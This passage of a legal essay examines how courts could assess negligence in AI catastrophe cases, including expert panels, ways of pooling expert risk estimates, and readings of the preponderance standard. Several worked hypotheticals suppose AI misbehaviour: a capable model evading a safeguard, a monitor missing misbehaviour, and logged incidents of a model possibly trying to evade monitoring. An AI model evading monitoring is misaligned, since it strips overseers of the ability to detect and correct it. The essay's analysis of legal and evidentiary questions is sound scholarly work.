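On December 31, 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published a new edition of their *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. According to ProPublica (2026), it ran to 1,682 pages, more than 90 of them on climate science. On January 29, 27 state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the climate chapter, and some also urged Congress to investigate the Center and consider cutting its funding (Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026)). The Center removed the chapter on February 6. Neither its letter nor the footnote recording the omission gave a reason (Green Building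 Law Update's *Climate Change Chapter Omitted from Federal Courts Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026)).

The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website for another six months. This may not have helped judges much, because most of them use the Center's version, the retired federal judge Nancy Gertner told Eos (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, 2026). In July President Trump ordered officials to look at the Academies' federal funding. On August 7 the Academies took the chapter down too, pending an independent review of how they had produced it. They said the review was not about the validity of climate science (Clark, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a hearing, *A Climate of Bias* (2026), for November 19.

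The critics' complaint about neutrality had some substance. Both authors have ties to Columbia University's center for climate change law. They thanked its director, Michael Burger, in the footnotes, and he also works with a law firm that represents cities suing oil companies. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, says that more than 40% of the text in the sections on linking extreme weather to climate change was copied or lightly reworded from an article Burger had led. If so, a lawyer for the plaintiffs contributed to guidance on a question his firm's clients might need to win.

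Jessica Wentz, who co-wrote the climate chapter, told ProPublica that she had never been a witness or a lawyer in a climate case and that the major lawsuits don't dispute the science of warming. The authors also say scientists and judges reviewed the chapter as rigorously as any other (Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026)). Even if the review missed something, the Center could have commissioned another review or had new authors revise the disputed passages. Instead, it removed the whole chapter 37 days after publishing it. Twenty-eight contributors to the manual objected that judges would now have less help evaluating witnesses hired by the parties (Earth.org's *‘Political Attack’*).

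An agency could not simply withdraw a court-appointed panel's report, because the report would be evidence in a lawsuit and both sides would have cross-examined the panel's members. But Pointer's panel relied mainly on money that Congress had given the courts, and a national panel on AI would probably need the same source.

### Designing a panel for AI catastrophe

Courts could divide the work using Pointer's distinction between general and individual causation. A national panel could study the total risk and how well broad types of safeguard reduce it. Each trial court would then decide how much of the risk came from the defendant's system and what the missing precaution would have changed. This division makes sense only if there are many cases. For a single lawsuit, a few advisers like Jones's would be cheaper and faster, and they could assess the five experts' methods without producing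 a figure of their own.

The time a panel takes could be an obstacle. Three years may be acceptable in a lawsuit over a past injury, but it is far too long for a judge who has been asked to stop a release. Cost should not be an obstacle, since even the $2 million national panel would cost only 0.4% as much as the $500 million precaution.

The bigger difference is that the implant panel had epidemiological studies to read. It could answer the legal question by saying that they showed no link, because the plaintiffs had to prove one. An AI panel that found no record of catastrophes would learn almost nothing about whether a safeguard reduces the risk by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. The panel would spend most of its time on Jones's question about what can stand in for missing studies, and other scientists are unlikely to be able to check its answer soon.

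The panel might therefore be most useful for deciding what to test. Cecil and Willging describe a lawsuit over a proposed school for children with disabilities, allegedly sited on an earthquake fault. Distinguished experts on opposing sides contradicted each other bitterly. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but he thought this unfair because the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the matter. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and he let the school go ahead.

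An AI developer has similar control over access to its model. A court-appointed expert could recommend running the model with and without the missing safeguard, and the judge could order the developer to allow the test.

#### Choosing the members

A judge would exclude employees and investors of the developer and its rivals. University researchers are harder to classify. Some may depend on AI companies for grants or computing power, and others on charities that fund work on AI safety. A researcher with no financial ties may still have campaigned for or against a pause in AI development.

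Schachtman (2026) argues in *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual* that commitment to a position can bias people more than profit does. He cites the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who wrote in 1980 that industry may play down hazards while environmentalists usually exaggerate them. People could easily make the same accusations against AI companies and AI safety groups.

If a judge excluded everyone with a tie or a known opinion, the people left might not know enough. In the 2025 survey of experts, many AI experts were unfamiliar with the core concepts of AI safety. A more practical rule would exclude anyone with a financial interest in the case or a public position on the defendant's conduct, and require the rest to disclose their funding, affiliations and past estimates. The judge could then look for a balanced group.

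But balance has to be measured against something. Suppose that every qualified candidate belongs to one of two camps. The worried camp thinks the precaution would have reduced the risk by 1 in 1,000, and the skeptical camp thinks 1 in 1 million. The judge draws members at random from a large pool, and they vote on whether the reduction was above the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. The chance that a majority says yes depends on the pool:

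| Worried share of the pool | Chance of "yes" with 5 members | Chance of "yes" with 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

If the pool is evenly divided, a single expert drawn at random is equally likely to come from either side. Appointing more experts reduces the role of chance, but it gives more power to whoever decides who belongs in the pool. That decision could easily change the balance of views. For example, a pool like the 2022 tournament's experts would probably include a larger share of people worried about catastrophic AI risk than a pool of its superforecasters.

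Real experts are less neatly divided than this, and some might change their minds after hearing the evidence, but the 2023 project gives little reason to expect that many would. A judge who appoints a panel on AI risk should probably assume that the choice of members will largely determine the panel's answer, and should explain that choice in writing so that the parties can challenge it.

#### One figure or several

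A single figure would be convenient because the court could compare it with 1 in 20,000, but it could also take the decision away from the jury. Cecil and Willging found that an appointed expert's report or testimony strongly influences the outcome of a case, and jurors who have heard five incompatible estimates would welcome one that had the court's approval.

A single figure can also hide how uncertain an expert is. Suppose a panel member thinks the precaution most likely reduced the risk by 1 in 1 million, but sees a 10% chance that it reduced the risk by 1 in 1,000. The member's probability-weighted average is about 1 in 10,000. The precaution was therefore worth its cost judged by the average, but not by the most likely value. If the judge asks only for "your estimate," the member might give either figure.

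It would be better for each member to report a range of values, with probabilities, for each of the three estimates, and to explain the reasons. Jones's advisers wrote separate reports, so the epidemiologist's different view is on the record. Averaging the members' figures into one number would hide such disagreements. If three members thought that a capable model would evade the missing safeguard and two thought it would not, the judge could order a test to find out.

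## Combining several expert estimates into one figure

A court that has heard all five experts in the worked case may still want one figure to compare with the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000. A figure calculated from several experts' estimates is called a pooled estimate. The choice of pooling method can decide the case, because some common methods give a figure above the break-even probability and others give one below it.

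### Four averages

The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are in order. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number. The geometric mean of five estimates is the fifth root of their product, which we can find by writing each estimate as a power of ten and averaging the exponents. The experts' estimates are 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the average exponent is −4.6 and the geometric mean is 10 to the power −4.6, or about 1 in 40,000.

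With the plain geometric mean, the pooled chances that an event happens and that it doesn't may not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, whose geometric mean is 0.0995. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the pooled chance that it happens is about 10%, and so is the pooled chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem by converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), taking the geometric mean of those odds, and converting the result back to a probability. In this example it gives 50%. For very small probabilities, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the two geometric means agree in the worked case.

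| Method | Pooled estimate | Expected loss avoided | Breach, if B is $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | No |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 40,000 | About $250 million | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 1 in 40,000 | About $250 million | No |
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 450 | About $22 billion | Yes |

Only the arithmetic mean implies breach, and it rests almost wholly on one witness. The fifth expert's 1 in 100 supplies 91% of the total, and the fourth and fifth experts together supply 99.9%. The other three could all have said zero without noticeably changing the result. Leaving out some of the experts gives these figures:

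| Experts included | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 450 |
| All but the fifth | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All but the fourth and fifth | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 270,000 |
| All but the first | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 360 |

Without the fifth expert, the arithmetic mean falls about ninefold, but the fourth expert's estimate still puts the developer in breach. The median and the geometric mean also depend on who testifies. If the first expert, who said 1 in 10 million, drops out, both rise above 1 in 20,000 and the developer is in breach by every method.

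### Rival theories and noisy readings

The argument for the arithmetic mean is strongest when the experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, and the listener can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a listener who hears estimates of 10% and 1% from two experts and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the listener's own probability should be half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, which is too low on that assumption.

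The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts' estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Suppose three laboratories measure how often a monitor misses misbehavior, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. They report 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, which is the natural guess. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 270, because an estimate ten times too high raises the sum far more than one ten times too low reduces it. The median is also 1 in 1,000, with the advantage that one botched measurement can't move it far.

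Medians do well on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But a court applying the Hand formula needs an expected loss, and the median can be a poor guide to that. If a precaution would save nothing under four theories and $100 billion under a fifth, the median saving is zero, but the expected saving is $20 billion if the five theories are equally likely.

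Even if the five experts are all estimating one true figure with random error, the geometric mean is probably too low for the formula. Their estimates are so scattered that their geometric mean could easily be eight times too high or too low. The precaution saves about $2 billion if the true figure is eight times higher, but only about $30 million if it is eight times lower. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability averaged over this uncertainty is about 1 in 4,000, which implies breach.

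The worried and skeptical groups in the 2023 project disagreed about how the world changes, so experts on AI risk are probably closer to holding rival theories. That favors an arithmetic mean, but not necessarily one with equal weights. Equal weights give the fifth expert a one in five chance of being right, and a court may have good reasons to think that is far too high. But to find no breach, it would have to be very sure that the fifth expert is wrong. Even if the other four are probably right that the benefit is smaller, a 0.5% chance that the fifth is right is enough for breach, since 0.5% of 1 in 100 is 1 in 20,000. For the fourth expert, the chance would have to be about 5%.

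Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also point out that it is "externally Bayesian," meaning that if all the experts agree on how strongly new evidence should change the odds, pooling their estimates before or after updating gives the same result. The arithmetic mean lacks this property in general. But when all the probabilities are small, evidence that triples every expert's odds roughly triples the arithmetic mean, so this property gives little reason to prefer the geometric mean in the worked case.

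### Experts who share evidence

Five experts who have read the same three papers are not five independent sources. If n experts have errors with a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With five experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7. Adding more experts of the same kind could never bring it above 2.

Treating experts who rely on the same source as one expert can change the result. Suppose the first three experts all base their low estimates on one study of a safeguard, and the court counts them as one estimate of 1 in 1 million. The remaining estimates are then 1 in 1 million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The median becomes 1 in 1,000 and the geometric mean about 1 in 4,600, so both now imply breach. The developer's lawyer would reply that the fourth and fifth experts also share a source, and cross-examination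 about what each witness has read could matter more than the choice of average.

Experts with separate evidence create the opposite problem. If everyone starts at 1 in 10,000, and two experts each see a different test result that makes the danger ten times as likely, each will report 1 in 1,000. Someone who knew both results would say about 1 in 100, but all four averages give 1 in 1,000. To get both situations right, whoever pools the estimates has to know where the experts' figures came from.

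### Bates's survey

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a contest essay by the health economist Bates, pools estimates of AI risk from 42 people, mostly readers of online forums where the topic is common. Bates asked them for the probability of each step in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe, given the steps before it. One step was that safe AI would be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and another was that an AI that gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. The average answers for the steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

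Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, so the median was too. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, and the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used as the headline figure, was 1.6%.

The results were so low because high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied together. A single answer of 5% keeps the product at or below 5%, however high the other answers are, because none can exceed 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that it is terrifyingly high.

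The method's main weakness is that it mixes answers from different people. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of three steps and a pessimist gives 90% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.1% and about 73%, which average 36.5%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from the two of them, the average product is only 12.5%. Mixing assumes that someone who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next, but people who are hopeful about AI tend to be hopeful about several steps at once. When a reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers, Bates found that the arithmetic mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%.

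A few very low answers also had a large effect. At another reader's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Other readers objected to the six-step model itself, because it leaves out catastrophes that don't pass through every step.

Bates's own results also make the 1.6% hard to defend as an overall probability. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. A court using the Hand formula should therefore prefer the arithmetic mean, and probably the 17.3% that keeps each person's answers together. But the choice won't always matter. With a 1% share for the defendant's system and a 2% reduction from the precaution, the worked case breaks even at a total risk of 25%, and all of these figures for the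 full group of 42 are below that. The choice of respondents could matter more. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the average answers multiply to 29.6% and the average when Bates asked directly was 39.1%, either of which would imply breach.

### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weights are hard to justify if some experts are better than others. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst, developed the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts. Besides the study's main questions, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, with answers that the organizers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts usually give three values, which they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

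These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the model turns this into a score. For N questions, it calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

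where s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is

accuracy score × informativeness score

and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can win by saying that almost anything might happen. The pooled estimate is then a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

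The accuracy score falls sharply when an expert is overconfident. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert has one true answer fall below their 5% value and one above their 95% value, and scores about 0.83. The second has three fall below and three above, and scores about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 400 times the weight of the second.

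Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, reviewed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts passed the usual statistical test of accuracy. Cooke and colleagues calculated performance weights from about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that combines accuracy with the narrowness of the ranges. But equal weights were slightly better on accuracy alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weighting won because its ranges were much narrower, which doesn't help a party that suffers a loss because the true answer was outside them.

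Critics doubt that the calibration tests are long enough. Many of these studies used only ten calibration questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo adds that the questions are often related, as when several cover the same economic indicator in different countries, so one surprise can count against a well-calibrated expert many times. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them.

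The model is much harder to apply to AI catastrophe. *Expert Elicitation* notes that people turn to expert judgment when other data don't exist, and the lack of data also makes the judgments hard to check. Colson and Cooke say that researchers rarely observe the quantities they most want to know, so even the successful tests show only that experts who did well on some calibration questions did well on others. For AI, those questions might cover benchmark scores or how often a safeguard fails in a trial. Judging by the tournament's results, good answers to them would be weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe.

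Another problem is that the model tests whether people can put sensible ranges around quantities, while the experts in the worked case disagree about whether a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. No practical number of calibration questions would distinguish between those two estimates. A court could still use the model for the part of the dispute that evaluators can measure, such as how much a safeguard reduces misbehavior in tests.

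### What judges and juries do

A factfinder doesn't have to pool the estimates. American jurors may accept all, part or none of an expert's opinion, and they may settle on a figure between two experts' figures if the evidence supports it. Lund and Iyer (2024), statisticians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* that logic also requires listeners to weigh an expert's number as evidence instead of adopting it as their own. If two forensic experts say the same thing, but one has made no errors in many realistic tests and the other has made several in a few, the first deserves more weight. The five experts on AI risk have no comparable record, so jurors would have to judge their reasons.

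Courts face a similar problem when experts disagree about what a business or a block of shares is worth. Each side's appraiser tends to produce a figure that suits the client, and a judge who simply splits the difference rewards whoever exaggerated more. In *Buffalo Tool & Die v. Commissioner* (1980), the US Tax Court warned that it might adopt one side's valuation if it found it much more convincing, leaving the other side with a serious financial loss, rather than settle on the compromise it suspected both sides expected. But in *Gonsalves v. Straight Arrow Publishers* (1997), Delaware's highest court reversed a decision in which the trial judge had treated the valuation as a choice between the two experts, and said that the judge had to reach an independent view.

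Splitting the difference is even less suitable for small probabilities, because it isn't clear where the middle is. Halfway between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million is about 1 in 200 if we average the probabilities, but about 1 in 32,000 if we average the powers of ten. Only the first implies breach, yet a judge could honestly describe either as a compromise. An appraiser's figure is also easier to check, since similar companies have sale prices.

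### How each rule invites exaggeration

If the parties knew that the court would use a particular average, they could choose witnesses to exploit it. The witnesses needn't lie, since lawyers can keep looking until they find someone with a convenient opinion.

The arithmetic mean favors the plaintiff. With five experts, a single estimate above 1 in 4,000 puts the mean above the break-even point, even if the other four estimates are zero. A single low estimate can't help the developer in the same way, because lowering the first expert's figure from 1 in 10 million to zero barely changes the mean.

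The geometric mean favors the developer. If the first expert says 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the pooled estimate falls from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 160,000, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. The plaintiff's most worried expert would have to raise their estimate from 1% to about 31% to push the plain geometric mean above the break-even point, and few jurors would believe an estimate that high.

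A side can move the median by calling more witnesses, but not by having them give more extreme figures. One more expert at 1 in 1,000 would move it from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. A judge can limit the number of experts, although the median then depends on how many each side is allowed. If experts were weighted by their performance on calibration questions, the sides would argue over which questions to use, and an expert who had done well on them could still exaggerate about the catastrophe.

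A factfinder who chooses the most convincing expert gives both sides a reason to present moderate estimates. The plaintiff in the worked case doesn't need a witness who says 1 in 100, because an estimate of 1 in 10,000 still puts the expected saving ($1 billion) above the precaution's cost ($500 million) and is much easier to defend.

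## Applying the preponderance standard to a probability

The preponderance standard, "more likely than not," is easy to apply to a question such as whether a driver ran a red light. In the worked case, though, the disputed fact is itself a probability. The plaintiff argues that the missing precaution would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000, and the developer denies it. Courts could sensibly apply "more likely than not" here in at least three ways, two of which give opposite results with the same five experts.

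### Why the catastrophe itself need not be likely

A plaintiff in a negligence case has never had to show that a catastrophe was more than 50% likely, though a juror might think otherwise. If that were the rule, a developer could reasonably refuse to spend $500 million to remove a 49% chance of a $10 trillion loss.

The mistake comes from confusing what the plaintiff has to prove with how firmly they have to prove it. A court could be 99% sure that a revolver has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The risk from pulling the trigger once is only 1 in 6, but the plaintiff has proved that risk far beyond the civil standard.

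Lord Lloyd dealt with the same confusion in *In re H. (Minors)*, a 1996 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. English courts can take a child into care if the child is "likely to suffer significant harm." A lawyer argued that "likely" must mean more likely than not, because courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. Lord Lloyd called this a non sequitur, and the other judges also rejected it.

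American courts have made a related mistake about causation. Gentry, in *Damned Causation*, describes a 1971 Ohio case in which a boy with a fractured skull died after a hospital sent him home. An expert put his chance of surviving with surgery at "maybe some place around 50%." The trial judge didn't let the jury consider causation, and Ohio's highest court treated "probable" as meaning more than 50%, a decision it later overruled. Gentry thinks such rules in effect require the defendant to have doubled the risk, and uses speeding to show how odd that would be. One study suggests that driving 1% faster raises the chance of a crash by 2%. A driver in a 70-mph zone would therefore have to reach 105 mph before a jury could blame the speed for the crash.

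The size of the harm does not change the standard of proof. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports Baroness Hale's view that courts should apply the same standard however grave the allegation or its consequences may be. The Hand formula already accounts for the seriousness of a catastrophe through L, the size of the loss, so a court that also relaxed the standard of proof would count it twice.

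### Three readings

On the *threshold reading*, the plaintiff must show that the marginal risk reduction more likely than not exceeded the break-even probability. Suppose the court gives each of the five experts a 20% chance of being right. Only the fourth and fifth experts' figures are above 1 in 20,000, so there is a 40% chance that the precaution was worth its cost. The developer was not in breach, because the standard requires a chance of more than 50%.

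Under the *averaging reading*, the court multiplies each credible figure by its chance of being right and uses the sum as P. The average of the five experts' figures is about 1 in 450, far above the break-even probability, so the developer was in breach.

On the *facts-first reading*, the plaintiff has to prove only the underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence. These might include what a test found, whether an earlier incident happened, or what the developer's staff knew. The court then evaluates the risk those facts created, without applying a separate 50% test to that evaluation.

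| Reading | What the court compares | Result with five equally credible experts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The chance that P is above 1 in 20,000 (40%) with 50% | No breach |
| Averaging | The average P (about 1 in 450) with 1 in 20,000 | Breach |
| Facts-first | The risk created by the proved facts with 1 in 20,000 | Depends on the facts and how the court evaluates them |

The averaging reading can also favor the developer. Suppose three equally credible experts say 1 in 15,000 and two say that the precaution would have done nothing. There is a 60% chance that the figure is above the break-even probability, so the developer is in breach on the threshold reading. But the average is 1 in 25,000. At that probability, the precaution would save an expected $400 million and cost $500 million, so there is no breach on the averaging reading.

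### Where the average comes from

The averaging reading follows from comparing the cost of taking the precaution with the cost of omitting it. Taking it costs B, whichever expert is right. The cost of omitting it depends on the expert. If p₁ is the first expert's figure and q₁ is the chance that the first expert is right, and so on for the others, the expected cost of omitting the precaution is

q₁p₁L + q₂p₂L + q₃p₃L + q₄p₄L + q₅p₅L

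Because L appears in every term, this equals

(q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + q₄p₄ + q₅p₅) × L

The part in brackets is the average of the experts' figures, weighted by credibility. Omitting the precaution is therefore negligent if B is less than the average P multiplied by L. In the worked case, the precaution costs $500 million and omitting it costs an expected $22 billion. The spread of the experts' figures affects the result only through the average, although people who dislike unknown odds might want to pay extra to avoid them.

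The threshold reading gives a different answer because it doesn't account for the size of the possible mistakes. If the court requires the precaution and one of the first three experts is right, society wastes between $400 million and $499 million. If the court excuses the developer, the net loss is $9.5 billion if the fourth expert is right and $99.5 billion if the fifth is. Choosing the more likely side keeps the number of mistakes low, but the court needs to use the average to keep their expected cost low.

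Careful people act on something like the average. A builder who thinks there is a 40% chance that a wall contains a live cable checks before drilling, even though there probably isn't one. Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the information available at the time, and such a developer would have taken a 40% chance of a huge loss seriously.

### The case for the threshold

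The averaging reading can look unfair to the developer. Suppose the court is 99% sure that the precaution would have achieved nothing and gives the fifth expert a 1% chance of being right. The average is then 1 in 10,000, and the developer is in breach. The developer's lawyers could fairly question whether the plaintiff has proved anything.

Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, defends the ordinary civil standard as a matter of equal treatment. Criminal courts demand more proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a claim for money, the two mistakes are equally bad. If the facts are as the plaintiff says, the plaintiff has a right to the money, and if they aren't, the defendant has a right to keep it. Each side should therefore bear the same risk of a mistake. In the worked case, the parties dispute compensation for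 a fairly small injury, so a wrong verdict would cost either side the same amount, but the $99.5 billion mistake would fall mainly on people outside the lawsuit.

The threshold reading also keeps a finding from depending on one outlying opinion. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 91% of the pooled average, but under this reading the chance that the precaution was worth its cost would be 40% whether that estimate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2.

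The argument from equal treatment is less persuasive once we ask what kind of probability P is. Leggatt, following the philosopher Hugh Mellor, distinguishes three kinds. *Chances* are features of the world, such as the chance of catching a disease after exposure to it. *Credences* are people's degrees of belief. *Epistemic probabilities* measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. If P is a chance, and one of the five experts has found its true value, a court can sensibly ask whether that value is above the break-even probability. But negligence depends on the danger the developer should have recognized from the evidence it had, which is closer to an epistemic probability. The experts' disagreement is then part of the evidence, and the court needs one figure that accounts for it.

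So the averaging reading fits negligence better in principle, but a court that uses it should have to explain how much weight it gives each expert.

### Future chances and lost chances

Courts already treat some uncertain events in nearly the way the averaging reading requires. In *Davies v. Taylor* (1974), a woman had left her husband five weeks before he died in a road accident. Her claim for the loss of his financial support depended on whether she would have gone back to him. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) quotes Lord Reid's view that a court can prove a past event but can only "evaluate the chance" of a future one. Lord Reid saw little difference between probabilities of 51% and 49%.

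Lord Diplock had drawn the same distinction four years earlier. When a court decides what happened in the past, he said, "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." When it assesses damages that depend on what will happen, or what would have happened without the wrong, it estimates the chances and adjusts the award. Australia's highest court took a similar approach in 1990, according to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Malec v JC Hutton Pty Ltd*. In an example from Canada's Supreme Court, quoted in Alexi's *Athey v. Leonati*, a plaintiff whose injury has a 30% chance of getting worse may receive 30% of the extra damages without having to show that it will probably get worse.

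P in the Hand formula also concerns what might happen with and without a precaution the defendant should have taken, so a plaintiff could reasonably ask a court to evaluate it in the same way. The first of two obstacles is that these cases are about the amount of damages, which a court can reduce by 70%, while breach is a yes-or-no question. In *In re B (Children)*, Lord Hoffmann said that when a legal rule requires proof of a fact, "the only values are 0 and 1." This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the court can estimate P as a chance and still reach a yes or no by comparing P × L with B.

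The other obstacle is that courts ignore chances they consider speculative. The Canadian test is a "real and substantial possibility." A developer could argue that 1 in 450 is not substantial, let alone 1 in 20,000. The plaintiff's best reply is that a smaller chance is worth taking seriously when the outcome would be worse, but most damages cases offer little support for this because they concern ordinary losses.

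Courts in medical cases have had to decide whether a change in probability can itself be an injury. In the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a cancerous lump as harmless, delaying treatment by nine months. The patient's chance of surviving ten years without disease fell from 42% to 25%. He could not show that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the worse outcome, and he lost by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls dissented, calling it "irrational and indefensible" that a patient who lost a 45% chance of recovery should get nothing when one who lost a 55% chance could recover damages. He would have required proof by the ordinary standard that the patient had lost a chance, and then let the court value that chance as best it could.

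Many American courts do roughly this. Using a 2015 survey, *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) counts 24 states with some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine. Suppose a death is worth $1 million, the patient already had a 60% chance of dying, and a doctor's carelessness raised that to 100%. If the patient dies, the family receives 40% of the value, or $400,000. Most of these courts treat the lost chance as the injury, so the family still has to prove its injury by a preponderance of the evidence.

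Pressman wants to extend the doctrine to all of tort law, but courts have mostly limited it to medical malpractice. In a 1986 product liability case, a contraceptive device had raised a woman's risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. She developed the disease but received no damages, because the court did not apply the doctrine and she could not show that the device had probably caused the disease.

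Loss-of-chance cases give courts a precedent for letting a plaintiff prove a change in risk, even when the harm was never likely. But the figures in *Gregg* came from the records of other patients with the same disease. A court that starts with an agreed fall from 42% to 25% does not have to resolve a disagreement between expert estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million. The doctrine also concerns causation and damages, which a court usually reaches only after finding that the defendant was careless.

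### Proved facts and a real possibility

English courts have dealt with disputed future risks more directly in cases about children. In *In re H*, a girl said that her stepfather had sexually abused her, and a local authority wanted to protect her younger sisters. The judge was not persuaded that the abuse had probably happened, but thought there was a real possibility that it had.

The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) explains the rule from the case that future harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility of it that a court cannot sensibly ignore, given "the nature and gravity of the feared harm." But by three votes to two, the House of Lords held that a court must base its prediction on facts proved on the balance of probabilities. The alleged abuse was the only reason to fear for the sisters, and the authority had not proved it, so the court could not make a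 care order. The House of Lords unanimously reaffirmed the requirement for proved facts in 2008. Baroness Hale explained that otherwise the state could break up families on suspicion, and the accused parent would have to prove that nothing had happened.

This is the facts-first reading in practice. It also helps answer the objection that small risks are speculative, since the size of the risk a court can ignore shrinks as the potential harm becomes graver. In the Hand formula, the break-even probability likewise falls as the loss, L, rises.

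Lord Lloyd, one of the two dissenters, thought that evidence too weak to prove an allegation could still be evidence of a future risk. He worried about a child with several separate grounds for concern, none of them proved. Suppose, similarly, that a developer's logs show four incidents in which its model may have tried to evade monitoring, each with a 40% chance of being genuine. A court that considered them one at a time would ignore all four, because none is more likely than not to be genuine. But if the incidents are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one was genuine. The court could account for this by asking the plaintiff to prove that the model had tried to evade monitoring at least once.

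Facts-first reasoning can also exaggerate a risk, because the court treats each probable finding as certain when it makes the next. Leggatt discusses an English case about a sick baby whose oxygen supply may have been turned off in hospital. For illustration, the judge put the chance that someone had turned it off at 55%, and the chance that a student nurse had done so by accident, if anyone had, at 60%. A court that took these questions in order would find that the nurse accidentally turned it off, although the probability of that is only 33%. An estimate of AI risk can depend on a longer chain of findings than this one, so a court should account for its uncertainty about earlier findings when it makes later ones.

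The closest American parallel comes from immigration law. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), a US Supreme Court case, a Nicaraguan woman said she would face torture if sent home, because of her own politics and those of her brother, whom the government had imprisoned and tortured. Federal law offered two kinds of protection. A bar on deportation to the dangerous country required proof that persecution was more likely than not, while asylum required a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The immigration judge had applied the more-likely-than-not test to both.

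The Supreme Court held that this was wrong for asylum. A person can have a well-founded fear of something with less than a 50% chance of happening, and the Court said that a 10% chance of being shot or tortured can be enough. It quoted a scholar's example of a country that kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labor camp. Anyone who escaped would have good reason to fear going back. The applicant has to establish the situation in the country with evidence, but does not have to show that it will probably lead to persecution.

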